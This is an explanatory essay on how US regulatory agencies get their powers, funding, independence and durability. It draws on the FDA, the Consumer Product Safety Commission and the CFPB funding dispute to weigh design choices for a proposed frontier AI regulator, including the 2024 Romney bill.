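# How new regulatory agencies are designed, and what their record predicts for a frontier AI regulator

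## What a regulatory agency is, and why one is proposed for frontier AI

A regulatory agency is a government body that a legislature creates to supervise one kind of activity in more detail than legislators could themselves. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses power reactors, and the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Senators, AI executives and academics have proposed a similar agency for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and for the frontier developers that train them. Congress has not created one, so the closest evidence of how it would behave is the record of older agencies: where their money and leaders came from, how they dealt with the firms they regulated, and how quickly they changed their rules.

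### Where an agency's powers come from

An agency can do only what a statute lets it do. Congress passes a law that describes a problem, assigns it to a new or existing agency, and lists the agency's powers. The most far-reaching of these is usually the power to write rules. A valid rule issued under that power binds the public and the courts to the same extent as a statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026).

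Congress attaches procedural requirements to this broad grant of power, most of them in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Agencies issue the vast majority of their rules through the act's informal process, known as notice-and-comment rulemaking, as Garvey (2017) notes in *A Brief Overview of Rulemaking and Judicial Review*. The agency publishes a draft, takes comments from anyone, and answers them when it issues the final rule. Many agencies must also send their significant rules to a White House office for review first, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Rulemaking Process* describes. Courts can strike down a rule that goes beyond the statute, and Congress can disapprove one under the Congressional Review Act. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Legislative Branch* page covers both that law and the Administrative Procedure Act.

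The other powers make the rules effective. Licensing reverses the usual presumption that a product may be sold, keeping it off the market until the agency approves it. Inspectors can enter a plant and read its records. Testing gives the agency evidence independent of the company. Fines make a breach expensive, and a power to halt sales lets the agency act before fault is settled.

Few agencies hold all of these powers at full strength. *An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt 2017) arranges the options for AI from mild to strict. A mild agency would publish standards, for example that a self-driving car must have fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, shown with 95 percent statistical confidence. The 1.13 figure comes from American driving in 2012. A stricter agency would order companies to disclose how their systems work, and the strictest would require proof that the car meets the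 standard before anyone may sell it.

The FDA's authority grew in a similar way, one statute at a time. A 1906 act set requirements for purity and labelling but left companies free to sell nearly any non-narcotic drug. In 1937 a Tennessee manufacturer dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison common in antifreeze, without testing the mixture for toxicity. More than a hundred people died, most of them children, before the FDA tracked down and destroyed the remaining stock. Congress responded in 1938 by giving the FDA authority to review drugs before sale.

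Even then, doctors could give patients an unapproved drug as long as they called the work an experiment. So when a company applied in 1960 to sell the sedative thalidomide, it had already handed out tens of thousands of doses. The FDA held up approval for a year because the company's claims did not match the animal trials. During that year the drug's link to severe birth defects became known, and Congress then tightened the law on clinical trials.

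Tutt uses this history to argue for creating an AI agency before an accident happens. The history also suggests that this would be difficult, because Congress closed each gap only after a specific failure, and a statute written before the failures has to guess where the gaps will be.

### One decision, from statute to penalty

In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The bill never passed, but the steps of a single regulatory decision are easiest to follow by imagining that it had.

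The bill would have covered any model that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, was available to people in the United States, and was either general-purpose or built for fields such as biology or hacking. It would have limited the office to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, and barred it from requiring tests for anything else.

Within a year of enactment, the head of the office, an Under Secretary of Commerce, had to issue regulations and design a test for developers to run. The Under Secretary also had to set a "baseline risk", a measure of how well a person could create one of these threats without access to any covered model. Libraries and search engines already contain a good deal about pathogens, so a model would not fail the test just because it could discuss them. The test had to determine whether the model made an attacker more dangerous than they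 would have been anyway.

A developer that wants to release a finished model runs the test and sends the results to the office with a written notice. The Under Secretary may open a review, which must be finished within 90 days. The review scores the results against a standard rubric, and the Under Secretary consults as needed with eight partner agencies, including the Energy Department and the National Security Agency. If the model's risks appear insufficiently mitigated, the Under Secretary may prohibit its release and must explain why. The company can ask for a second review, which takes up to 90 days, and can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who has another 90 days to decide.

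A person who knowingly released a prohibited model faced up to ten years in prison. Breaking any other requirement carried a penalty of up to $1 million a day, and the Attorney General could go to court to enforce the act.

This process had some weak points. The developer ran the test, and the office only read the results. The review was optional. The text did not expressly bar a company from releasing its model during the 90 days, although the Secretary could have set timelines by regulation. A company that used both the second review and the appeal could have waited about nine months for a final answer, which is a long time in a field where developers release new models several times a year.

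### Why a general-purpose model fits badly into sectors

The United States already has many regulators that deal with AI. Most are sector regulators, which oversee one industry or kind of product, such as medicines, aircraft or securities. The proposals are for a dedicated regulator, whose main task would be to oversee frontier models and their developers, whatever sector the models are used in.

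In one afternoon, a patient might ask an AI model whether two prescriptions are safe to take together, a bank programmer might have the same model write part of a payments system, and someone else might ask it to find security flaws in the code of a common internet router. The FDA approves medical devices that contain AI, so it has some claim to regulate the first use. Bank supervisors can ask the bank how it checks its software. The third use, which may be the most dangerous, doesn't belong to any sector.

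Yet all three answers came from the same model, and its developer had settled the training and safeguards before any of these people used it. A sector regulator deals with the model only as its own industry uses it. If the fault lies in the model, each regulator has to discover it separately, and none of them has clear authority over the company that could fix it. Tutt made the same argument in 2017 about a hypothetical algorithm that could both drive a car and fly an aircraft, which two agencies might regulate in different ways. Senator Mazie Hirono made the point more simply at a U.S. Senate hearing in May 2023, noting that the same tool that writes a funny joke can produce material for election fraud.

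This argument supports having somebody examine the model itself, but it does not necessarily justify letting the same body decide whether a hospital may rely on it. Much of the disagreement among supporters of regulation is about which decisions that body should make.

### The choices inside the word "agency"

Deciding to create a dedicated regulator leaves most of its design undecided. Tutt argued for one but left open whether a commission or a single director should run it and how accountable it should be to politicians. The bills also differ on points like these, as older agencies have for a century.

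An agency needs money to use its powers. The money can come from appropriations, which the legislature votes, usually each year, or from industry fees, which regulated firms pay per application or according to their size. An agency can be led by one head or a multi-member commission. Its leaders may also have removal protection, which means a president can dismiss them only for stated causes, such as neglect of duty, rather than at will. Lawyers use the term "insulation" for features like these that make an agency harder for a president, a legislature or an industry to control.

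Jurisdiction determines which models and risks the agency has authority over, and what happens where another agency already claims authority. The 2024 bill defined the agency's jurisdiction using a computing threshold and a list of five threats.

Capture occurs when regulation steadily shifts toward the regulated industry's interests and away from the public's. One safeguard is to limit staff moves between the agency and the firms it oversees. These limits make hiring harder, because most of the people best able to judge frontier models work for the companies that build them, for more than ordinary civil service pay. To address this, the 2024 bill proposed up to 50 posts outside the normal federal rules on hiring and pay.

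Finally, speed is the time an agency needs to change its rules after the technology changes. Under the 2024 bill, the office could not have changed its own computing threshold. The Secretary of Commerce would have sent Congress recommendations at least every two years, and the threshold would have changed only if Congress acted on them.

These choices interfere with one another. Fees free an agency from the annual budget fight, but an agency that depends on them may start catering to the firms that pay, according to the *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (2023), a set of possible designs from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington policy group. The group also considered staffing an AI authority with rotating fellows from industry and universities, which would keep its knowledge current but create conflicts of interest and shorten its institutional memory.

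### From "An FDA for Algorithms" to the 2024 bill

The idea is older than ChatGPT. Ryan Calo, a law professor, proposed a Federal Robotics Commission in 2014. Tutt's article, published three years later, covered any sufficiently complex and dangerous algorithm, whether or not it was in a robot. Tutt wanted an agency with a broad mandate that could act before harm occurred and had final authority over algorithmic safety in every kind of product, though it would not have scrutinized most algorithms. People kept using the comparison with the FDA, and the AI Now Institute, a policy institute that has collected the proposals, traces a series of them from 2017 onward.

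On 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked each witness at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing what rules they would make for AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, first proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale" of capability and can take the licence away, then safety tests and independent audits. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was needed for future, more powerful systems, not the models of the day. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman said a threshold of computing power would be the easiest way to define what the law should cover, but a threshold of capability, such as being able to help create new biological agents, would be more accurate, though harder to write.

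Gary Marcus, a New York University professor, asked for a safety review like the FDA's before the wide release of AI systems, and for a nimble agency that could recall products afterwards. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed, arguing that existing regulators could act in their own fields and that waiting for a new agency might delay them. But she conceded to Senator Chris Coons that those regulators lacked resources and legal powers. Several senators from both parties, including Richard Durbin and Lindsey Graham, backed a federal agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

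Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a one-page framework for AI legislation on 8 September 2023 (Inside Privacy, *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, 2023). In the version on Senator Blumenthal's website, developers of advanced general-purpose models, and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would have to test their models before release and report serious incidents. The body could audit them, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules.

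Opponents particularly criticized licensing. The R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, by Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, predicted that it would lead to technological stagnation and a loss of American leadership. The AI Now Institute, which does not oppose strong regulation, worried instead that companies might earn certificates through superficial compliance and that industry might capture the agency.

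Romney's 2024 bill was much narrower than earlier proposals. It dropped facial recognition and the broad category of high-risk uses, and covered only weapons and cyber attacks. It replaced the independent body with an office inside the Commerce Department, with a $50 million authorisation and staff on loan from partner agencies. This design fits the findings of *Paths to an AI Agency* (Kelly, 2024) that Congress and presidents tended to assemble new agencies from existing units, and that smaller bodies were easier to create. The bill still lapsed when the Congress ended, two weeks after Romney introduced it on 19 December.

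Congress has still not created a regulator for frontier AI. By mid-September 2026, dozens of AI bills were before the two chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three serious frontier proposals: the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would place a new regulator in the Commerce Department, which already houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office that tests frontier models. Meanwhile, a White House task force is setting its own deadlines for developers. A new Congress convenes in January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by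 then will have to be reintroduced.

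## How an agency's structure gets chosen, and how far past agencies can predict

Some of the lawmakers who vote on an agency's structure never wanted the agency, and they expect concessions in return for their votes. Congress therefore rarely designs an agency by studying its task and choosing the money, leaders and procedures that would make the best regulator.

### Why supporters and opponents both weaken an agency

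The main point of political scientist Terry Moe's 1989 book chapter, *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*, is that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective," according to Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes on the chapter.

Moe begins with the interest groups that want an agency. They would prefer to hire professionals and give them room to work. But their allies may lose the next election, and an agency with wide discretion becomes dangerous to them once opponents run it. So the groups write detailed rules into the statute, keep political appointees to a minimum, and require court-like procedures for decisions, which outsiders find hard to disturb. These constraints protect the agency from future opponents, but they also slow it down while the groups' allies are in charge.

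When opponents can't stop the bill, they bargain over its details. They ask for the right to present evidence, to appeal and to delay, and they want the agency to justify its decisions with "objective" assessments of the consequences. Each request sounds fair, but together they let a regulated firm fight every decision. Presidents then add structures of their own, because they want agencies they can direct.

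In Moe's account, both sides shaped the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplace safety. Labor unions, worried about unfriendly administrations, added awkward mechanisms to force the agency to act. Business groups won a fragmented structure, in which a separate commission reviews the agency's enforcement cases.

Romney's 2024 AI bill had provisions that fit both descriptions. It would have fixed the computing threshold in the statute, which would have stopped a hostile official from raising it but also a friendly one from updating it. It would also have given developers a second review and then an appeal, both of which were in the bill as introduced, before the committee stage where opponents usually win such concessions. Such bargaining continues from draft to draft, and provisions were also dropped between two House drafts in 2026.

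In 1987, Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast proposed a different purpose for procedure. An agency knows far more about its work than politicians do, and watching it closely takes a lot of effort. According to Wikisum's *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast*, they hypothesized that much of administrative law exists to help elected politicians keep control of policy without that effort. Under notice-and-comment rulemaking, for example, firms and advocacy groups read the drafts, and those who object complain to Congress or sue. This alerts politicians with little effort on their part, and an agency that expects a fight may change the rule in advance.

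So a right of appeal can be a way to sabotage the agency on Moe's account and a way to control it on the other. On both accounts, its designers chose it for some reason other than making the agency better at its task. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* offers some evidence against the control account. It covers a reform of the fees that Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, pays to doctors. During notice and comment, the agency responded more to doctors who expected lower fees than to the people the reform was supposed to benefit. In that case the procedure gave the losers a second chance to influence the reform, which is closer to Moe's view.

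### The Consumer Product Safety Commission

In 1972 Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) and gave it power over the safety of virtually every consumer product. Earlier safety law had covered only particular household goods, such as flammable fabrics, refrigerator doors, poisons and toys (Kelman 1974, *Regulation by the numbers*). The commission could investigate injuries, set mandatory standards and order recalls, and its commissioners served fixed terms. Two of the three scholars who made the leash argument had already studied the commission in their doctoral theses, and Moe used it as a main example.

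The trouble was the procedure the commission had to follow to write a standard. When it decided that a product needed one, it had to publish a notice inviting outsiders, such as trade associations, standards bodies and consumer groups, to submit an existing standard or offer to develop a new one. If a competent outsider came forward, the commission generally had to let that outsider write the draft. The commission's staff then had to check the draft, build the case for it, and take it through public comment.

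Weingast (1978) examined this "offeror process" and also found that the commission had inadequate analytic capacity, which was a problem because it had to judge other people's engineering. Outsiders also set much of the agenda, because anyone could petition for a rule and the commissioners were slow to set their own priorities.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission did not need to set a standard before a product could be recalled. Between May 1973 and June 1977, companies reported or the commission identified 495 substantial product hazards. Even so, the audit that gave this figure was titled *The Consumer Product Safety Commission Has No Assurance That Product Defects Are Being Reported and Corrected*.

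Congress loosened the offeror process in 1978. The amendment notes on CustomsMobile show a new route that let outsiders work with the commission to develop a standard. The larger change came in 1981, when the new Reagan administration wanted to abolish the commission. Congress kept it but cut its budget and rewrote its statute.

The rewrite replaced the offeror process with other obstacles. The commission now had to defer to a voluntary industry standard if that standard would reduce the risk adequately and firms were likely to follow it. To issue a mandatory rule, it had to show that the benefits bore a reasonable relationship to the costs and that it had chosen the least burdensome option. In Moe's account, an agency's opponents ask for "objective" assessments like these.

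In most cases the commission must still defer to standards that private industry mostly drafts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* (2018). The GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the commission relies on voluntary corrective action by companies more often than on mandatory action. Section 6(b) requires the commission to notify a company before releasing information that would identify the company's product. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that opposes the rule, describes the process as laborious in *Delay and Secrecy* (2019) and blames it for late warnings.

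In 2008 Congress partly reversed course by ordering the commission to turn voluntary standards for certain products into mandatory ones without the usual cost-benefit analysis. The Regulatory Review's *The Challenge of Keeping Hazardous Consumer Products Off the Market* (2014) reports that industry, consumer groups and other experts later told auditors they generally agreed that the faster procedure could improve response times. Some of the commission's officials warned against giving too little weight to the cost-benefit requirement.

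Moe concluded that the commission's structure "was a means of political attack and defense." The history mostly supports this, although the offeror process is hard to assign to one side because it gave both consumer groups and industry a place in the drafting.

### Which structures last

Moe and the leash theorists both assume that an agency's structure lasts. Bargaining hard over an agency's statute makes little sense if the next Congress can easily rewrite it. David Lewis, another political scientist, tested that assumption with data on agencies created since the Second World War.

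*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) pointed out that Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study of 421 government agencies favoured those that survived. Kaufman had picked agencies that existed in 1923 or in 1973, so he missed any that were created and abolished between those dates. His finding that only 27 had ended had been the best evidence for scholars' belief that agencies almost never die.

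*The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) starts from the federal government's own manual, which lists agencies and the dates they ended. Of 423 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, 250 (59 percent) had ended by the close of 1997, and the median lifetime was ten years. Termination here means the end of the organisation, and another agency usually takes over the work. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, a new board in the Transportation Department took over its remaining duties.

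Lewis then estimated how features of an agency's design changed its expected lifetime. The model uses the logarithm of years survived, so a feature with coefficient *b* multiplies the typical lifetime by *e^b*. Creation by statute rather than by executive action had a coefficient of 0.49, which multiplies the lifetime by about 1.6. Exemption from the normal White House budget review had a coefficient of 1.41, which multiplies it by about four. Agencies with that exemption had close to a 60 percent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 20 percent for the others.

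Fixed terms for leaders mattered less. They raised an agency's chance of surviving fifty years from about 25 to 35 percent, and that estimate barely passed a lenient test of statistical significance. Being run by a commission shortened an agency's life by about half once Lewis controlled for the fixed terms and party-balance rules that commissions often have.

Lewis's explanation was that insulated agencies stay closer to what the middle of Congress wants, and that the middle of Congress changes more slowly than the presidency. Lewis assumed the first part because no measure of policy worked across hundreds of agencies. Harry Truman's career illustrates the motive for insulating agencies. As a senator in the 1930s, Truman wanted an independent commission to regulate the waterways because "transportation should be no political football." As president, he complained that transport policy was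 fragmented and came to favour a single department.

Elections are the main danger to an agency's survival. In Lewis's 2002 analysis, having a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created raised its risk of termination in any given year by about 67 percent. Having one party control both the White House and Congress roughly doubled the risk. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) found that the risk does not fall steadily as agencies get older, and argued that politicians have to learn about an agency before they decide to end it.

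Presidents who can't persuade Congress to create an agency often set one up themselves (Howell and Lewis 2002). An AI office created that way could start sooner, but in Lewis's simulations agencies created by executive action were 20 to 30 percentage points less likely to reach their fiftieth year.

Lewis's data count the CPSC as a survivor and leave out the cuts and new statute of 1981. The party measure also misses the danger to the commission, because it treats Reagan as a friendly president on the grounds that a fellow Republican signed the founding act. Lewis got similar results overall when he used ideological scores instead of party labels. Neither version of the analysis measures whether the agencies that lasted did their jobs.

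### Measuring independence

Lewis recorded each agency's insulating features when it was created, but Congress keeps amending statutes. In *What Makes an Agency Independent?* (2015), Jennifer Selin measured agencies as they stood in current law. She coded 50 structural features of 321 federal agencies and bureaus, including the length of leaders' terms, whether the White House reviewed the agency's budget and rules, and whether the agency could go to court with its own lawyers.

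Nobody can observe independence directly, so Selin used a statistical model that infers it from the way agencies' structural features occur together. The model gives each agency two scores, one for limits on whom politicians can appoint and dismiss, and one for limits on their power to review the agency's policy decisions. Both scales have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores come from Selin's 2013 working paper and predate recent court rulings on removal.

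| Agency | Limits on choosing leaders | Limits on reviewing policy |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Board | 1.87 | 3.82 |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | 1.73 | 3.36 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 1.42 | 1.97 |
| Food and Drug Administration | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | −0.72 | 4.03 |
| Federal Aviation Administration | −0.79 | 2.08 |

Selin checked the scores against a 2007–08 survey in which nearly 2,400 federal executives rated how much influence the White House and each party in Congress had over their agency's policy. In the 86 agencies that both covered, executives reported less political influence where politicians had less power to review policy. On a scale from 0 to 4, the predicted rating of White House influence fell from 3.7 for the White House drug policy office to 2.5 for the Federal Reserve. Limits on choosing leaders made no detectable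 difference.

Selin raised an innocent explanation for that second result. A president who has appointed a loyal agency head may not need to interfere, so the staff see no pressure. Still, in *Measuring the formal independence of regulatory agencies* (2012), a study of 175 regulators worldwide, Hanretty and Koop also questioned whether the method of appointing executives belongs in a measure of independence.

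The 2026 AI bills would put the regulator inside the Commerce Department. The Federal Aviation Administration is also a bureau inside a department, and its scores show policy decisions slightly better shielded than those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent commission. The gap is small enough to be measurement error. A regulator's independence doesn't depend only on its location, and the rules on budgets, White House review and lawsuits matter a lot.

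Independence also does not determine whether a regulator works well. On paper, the CPSC is almost as insulated as the Federal Reserve, yet it struggled for years to issue standards. Its procedures and budget held it back, and Selin's scores barely include either. In a wider comparison covering 1998 to 2021, *Bureaucratic Autonomy and the Policymaking Capacity of United States Agencies* links greater structural independence with greater capacity to make policy, though it notes newer research that challenges the link.

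### Choosing agencies to compare with an AI regulator

Anyone can find an old agency that supports their view of AI regulation. In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, observed that earlier writers on advanced AI had mostly picked their cases by intuition. To choose more systematically, Anderson-Samways and colleagues scored federal agencies on five variables.

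They measured the intensity of regulation by counting binding words such as "shall" and "must" in each agency's published rules, and expertise by the share of staff with a doctorate. The enforcement score combined the number and size of fines since 2000 against companies now in the S&P 500. For the last two variables, they searched the rules for terms about assessing risk and about assessing uncertainty. They combined the scores and treated any agency at or above the 95th percentile as a candidate, a cut-off they called arbitrary.

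Removing agencies that do little regulating left sixteen. The Environmental Protection Agency came first, with nearly double the score of the second-place Federal Reserve on a scale that preserves the size of the gaps. Six of the sixteen regulate finance. The list also includes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the FDA, the Federal Aviation Administration and its separate office for commercial space launches, but not the CPSC.

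The scores are crude, as Anderson-Samways and colleagues acknowledged. The FDA got zero for uncertainty, although it decides whether to approve drugs based on clinical trials. It also tends to stop sales of dangerous products rather than impose fines, so a count of fines understates how strict it is. A sixth variable, attention to unlikely but catastrophic risks, might have been the most relevant to frontier AI, but the researchers dropped it because the search terms gave no valid results. They presented the list as candidates for closer study and did not endorse any agency's approach.

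A more serious problem is that the scores cover only agencies that exist today, so they leave out regulators that Congress abolished, even if we might learn a lot from their failures. Kaufman's sample had a similar gap. High scores also go to agencies with many rules, many experts and large fines, which helps identify strong regulators to copy but does little to explain why others turned out weak.

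### What an agency's history can show

Even a perfect list of comparable agencies would be short, because the United States has had only a few regulators that had to approve a dangerous new technology before anyone could use it. Those few also differ in dozens of ways. Larger samples help less than they seem to. Lewis's sample had 423 agencies, but only 23 had party-balance rules. Another estimate, of the effect of protecting agencies from presidential reorganisation, came from a group in which only one agency had ended.

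Congress also insulates an agency when it distrusts the president who will control it. That distrust can itself affect the agency for decades, so its effects are hard to separate from those of the agency's structure. Lewis's results held after controlling for divided government at an agency's creation and for the kind of work it did, but these controls are only proxies. Lewis would have preferred to measure an agency's support among the groups it served but had no data on it.

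The difficulty of an agency's job is the other confounder, because a hard and contested job attracts more opponents, and more opponents usually means a worse design. The CPSC had to cover thousands of products, and its rules could antagonize whole industries. Its offeror process would have slowed any agency, but the difficulty of its job may also explain part of the delay in its standards.

A history can show a mechanism step by step. The commission needed a standard, the law gave the drafting to outsiders, and understaffed officials then had to check work they had not done. This is good evidence that such a rule can delay an agency, but it doesn't show how much delay the rule caused or that the commission would have been quick without it. After 1981 the offeror process was gone, but new requirements hindered the commission.

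The case is stronger if the same steps appear in a second agency with a different industry and different politics. It is stronger still when Congress changes one provision and leaves the rest of the agency alone, because the staff, the leaders and much of the politics stay the same. The CPSC's 2008 law doesn't allow that comparison because, besides speeding up some standards, it raised the commission's authorised budget and maximum penalties. Faster rules afterwards could therefore have had other causes.

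The mechanism must also apply to frontier AI. A frontier regulator would deal with a small number of very large developers, so the CPSC's difficulty in tracking thousands of manufacturers is weak evidence about it. The CPSC's dependence on outsiders for technical drafting is much stronger evidence, since frontier developers know more about their models than any government office does. A mechanism that appears in several agencies and fits the AI industry is a reason to change a bill, while one that appears in a single agency is a reason to ask the bill's sponsors about it. Neither gives the odds that a particular AI regulator would fail.

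## Who pays for the agency, and who can cut the money

US regulators get their money in four main ways, and many agencies combine them.

| Route | Who decides the amount | Who can stop it | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation | Congress, starting from the president's request | Either chamber, or the president by veto | Attention to the legislators who write spending bills |
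| Transfer from another public body | A formula, sometimes with the agency's head | Congress, or a head who does not ask | Distance from Congress and industry, dependence on the head |
| Fee per application | Congress or the agency, often after talks with industry | Congress, or applicants who stop applying | Fast decisions and satisfied applicants |
| Levy on all regulated firms | A rate in the statute, or the agency's budget divided among the firms | Congress, or a large firm that shrinks or leaves | Care for the firms that pay most |

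### Yearly appropriations

A bill that creates an agency usually authorises a sum of money, but the agency gets the money only if Congress passes a separate appropriation. For example, Mollenkamp reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* that a House draft of June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI for three years. A later Congress would not have to provide any of that money.

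If Congress has not passed its annual spending bills by 1 October, when the fiscal year starts, it usually passes a stopgap law that continues the previous year's spending. This is hard on any agency, and harder on a new one, which has no previous spending to continue. Stopgap laws also generally bar agencies from starting new activities.

Besides setting an agency's total budget, Congress can use the yearly vote to move money between programmes and to encourage, require or forbid a particular activity, including a rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2026). The argument for appropriations is that they give elected officials a regular chance to correct an agency that has gone wrong. They also give regulated firms a regular chance to complain, and an unpopular decision in March can lead to a smaller budget in October. The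 CPSC's 1981 budget cut shows how severe such cuts can be.

### A transfer from the central bank

Congress tried to avoid this yearly exposure when it created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its response to the financial crisis. The bureau regulates consumer financial products such as mortgages, credit cards and payday loans. It is formally part of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, but the Fed does not control it.

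Each quarter, the bureau's director decides how much money is "reasonably necessary" for its work, and the Federal Reserve must transfer that amount, up to a yearly cap. The statute bars the congressional appropriations committees from reviewing the transfers. The bureau can keep unspent money for later years. Other financial regulators also operate outside appropriations, but they generally fund themselves with fees from the firms they regulate or with investment income.

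This arrangement changes who decides to spend the money, but it leaves taxpayers no better or worse off. The Federal Reserve normally gives its surplus to the Treasury, so each dollar it sends to the bureau is a dollar the Treasury does not get.

Dodd-Frank set the cap at 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, which were $4.98 billion, so the cap for fiscal year 2013 was $597.6 million. It then rose each year with an index of state and local government pay, reaching $823 million in fiscal year 2025.

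Payday lenders challenged the arrangement in court. The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only through "Appropriations made by Law", and the lenders' trade association argued that Congress had given away its power over appropriations. A federal appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed it in May 2024 by seven votes to two. Katten's *Supreme Court finds CFPB funding constitutional* quotes the holding that an appropriation needs only to identify a source of public money and authorise spending for designated purposes. Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch dissented because they thought the Constitution required more legislative control over where the money comes from and where it goes (Mayer Brown, 2024).

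So Congress could lawfully fund an AI regulator in the same way. It could also cut that funding later, as it soon did to the CFPB. A 2025 budget law lowered the percentage in the bureau's funding formula from 12 to 6.5 and left the rest unchanged. On the 2009 base, 6.5 percent is about $324 million, and twelve years of pay adjustments bring that to $446 million for fiscal year 2025, 46 percent less than under the old formula. The transfer had spared the bureau a yearly fight over funding, but Congress could still cut the money by amending the statute once, and a procedure called reconciliation let the Senate pass the change with a simple majority.

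### When the agency's head does not want the money

The formula limited how much the director could ask for, but it set no minimum. As early as 2018, an acting director, Mick Mulvaney, requested nothing for one quarter and ran the bureau on its savings. The bureau's unspent balance fell by $120 million that year, and later directors built it up again.

In February 2025 President Trump fired Rohit Chopra, the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and temporarily gave the job to Russell Vought, who also ran the White House budget office. Chopra had already drawn $494 million for the first half of the fiscal year. Vought told the Federal Reserve that the bureau's reserves were "excessive" and requested no more money. The balance available for general expenses fell from $350 million in April to $115 million at the end of September.

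In November 2025 Vought obtained an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel that would have made the refusal permanent. Dodd-Frank lets the bureau draw on the "combined earnings" of the Federal Reserve, and the office concluded that "earnings" meant profits. The Fed earns interest on its bonds and pays interest on banks' deposits. After it raised rates to fight inflation, its interest costs exceeded its income from 2022 onwards, but it kept funding the bureau. On the office's reading, there was nothing to draw and the director had no duty to ask. The bureau told a court that it expected to run out of money in early 2026.

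That court had already forbidden Vought to dismantle the bureau during a lawsuit by its employees' union and others. In *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought*, decided on 30 December 2025, Judge Amy Berman Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the Justice Department had misread the statute. She wrote that the shortfall was "the intended result of the defendants' own actions". Former Federal Reserve officials had told the court that the central bank never truly operates at a loss, because it records its own shortfalls as an asset to pay down from later income.

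*Why Judge Jackson is wrong* (2026), from the consumer finance law blog Consumer Finance Monitor, defended the profits reading and argued that the court's interpretation created its own constitutional problem.

Ten days after the ruling, Vought asked the Federal Reserve for $145 million. One persuasive guess from Consumer Finance Monitor is that he wanted to avoid running out of money during an appeal, which would have forced him to lay off people whom the court had forbidden the bureau to lay off.

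Two more judges reached the same result. In March 2026 Judge Edward Davila in California held that "earnings" meant revenue and ordered the bureau to keep requesting funds indefinitely. The bureau appealed in May. In late September a federal court in Oregon ruled for a group of state attorneys general, holding that the refusal was unlawful and violated the separation of powers. According to *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026), the ruling requires the current acting director, Mark Paoletta, to request the necessary funding. Paoletta took over when Vought's term ended on 1 August (Berry, 2026, *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*).

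The rulings restored the bureau's funding requests but not its earlier budget. Davila's order, for instance, covers "the amount determined by the Director to be reasonably necessary", so the director still decides how much to request. After the $145 million request, Vought asked for $75.8 million in the spring and $51.7 million in the summer. In the summer request, *Funds Transfer Request, FY 2026 Quarter 4* (2026), Vought wrote that he was asking for the money only to comply with Jackson's injunction and that the bureau could do its legal duties with "a significantly smaller budget".

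Vought had asked for nothing in the first quarter, so this brings the total for fiscal year 2026 to about $272 million. That is roughly 58 percent of the $467 million or so that the reduced formula allowed. The bureau's staff fell from 1,758 in fiscal year 2024 to 1,174 in March 2026.

Part of this protection is also temporary. In June 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington sent the injunction back to Jackson to consider whether to "modify, suspend, or dissolve" it (Mealey's, 2026, *Divided D.C. Circuit Grants Limited Remand In CFPB Firings Injunction Appeal*). The Oregon and California rulings rest on the funding law itself, so ending the injunction would not undo them. That month, all 11 Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee backed a bill to restore the bureau's funding and lock it in (Berry, 2026, *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding*).

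The designers of the CFPB guarded against a hostile Congress, but they let one person, the director, decide whether to request money. That works only while the director wants the agency to function. For an AI regulator, the direct remedy is to remove the request, so that the agency receives a fixed sum each year unless Congress changes the law. A statute could also keep the request and set a minimum.

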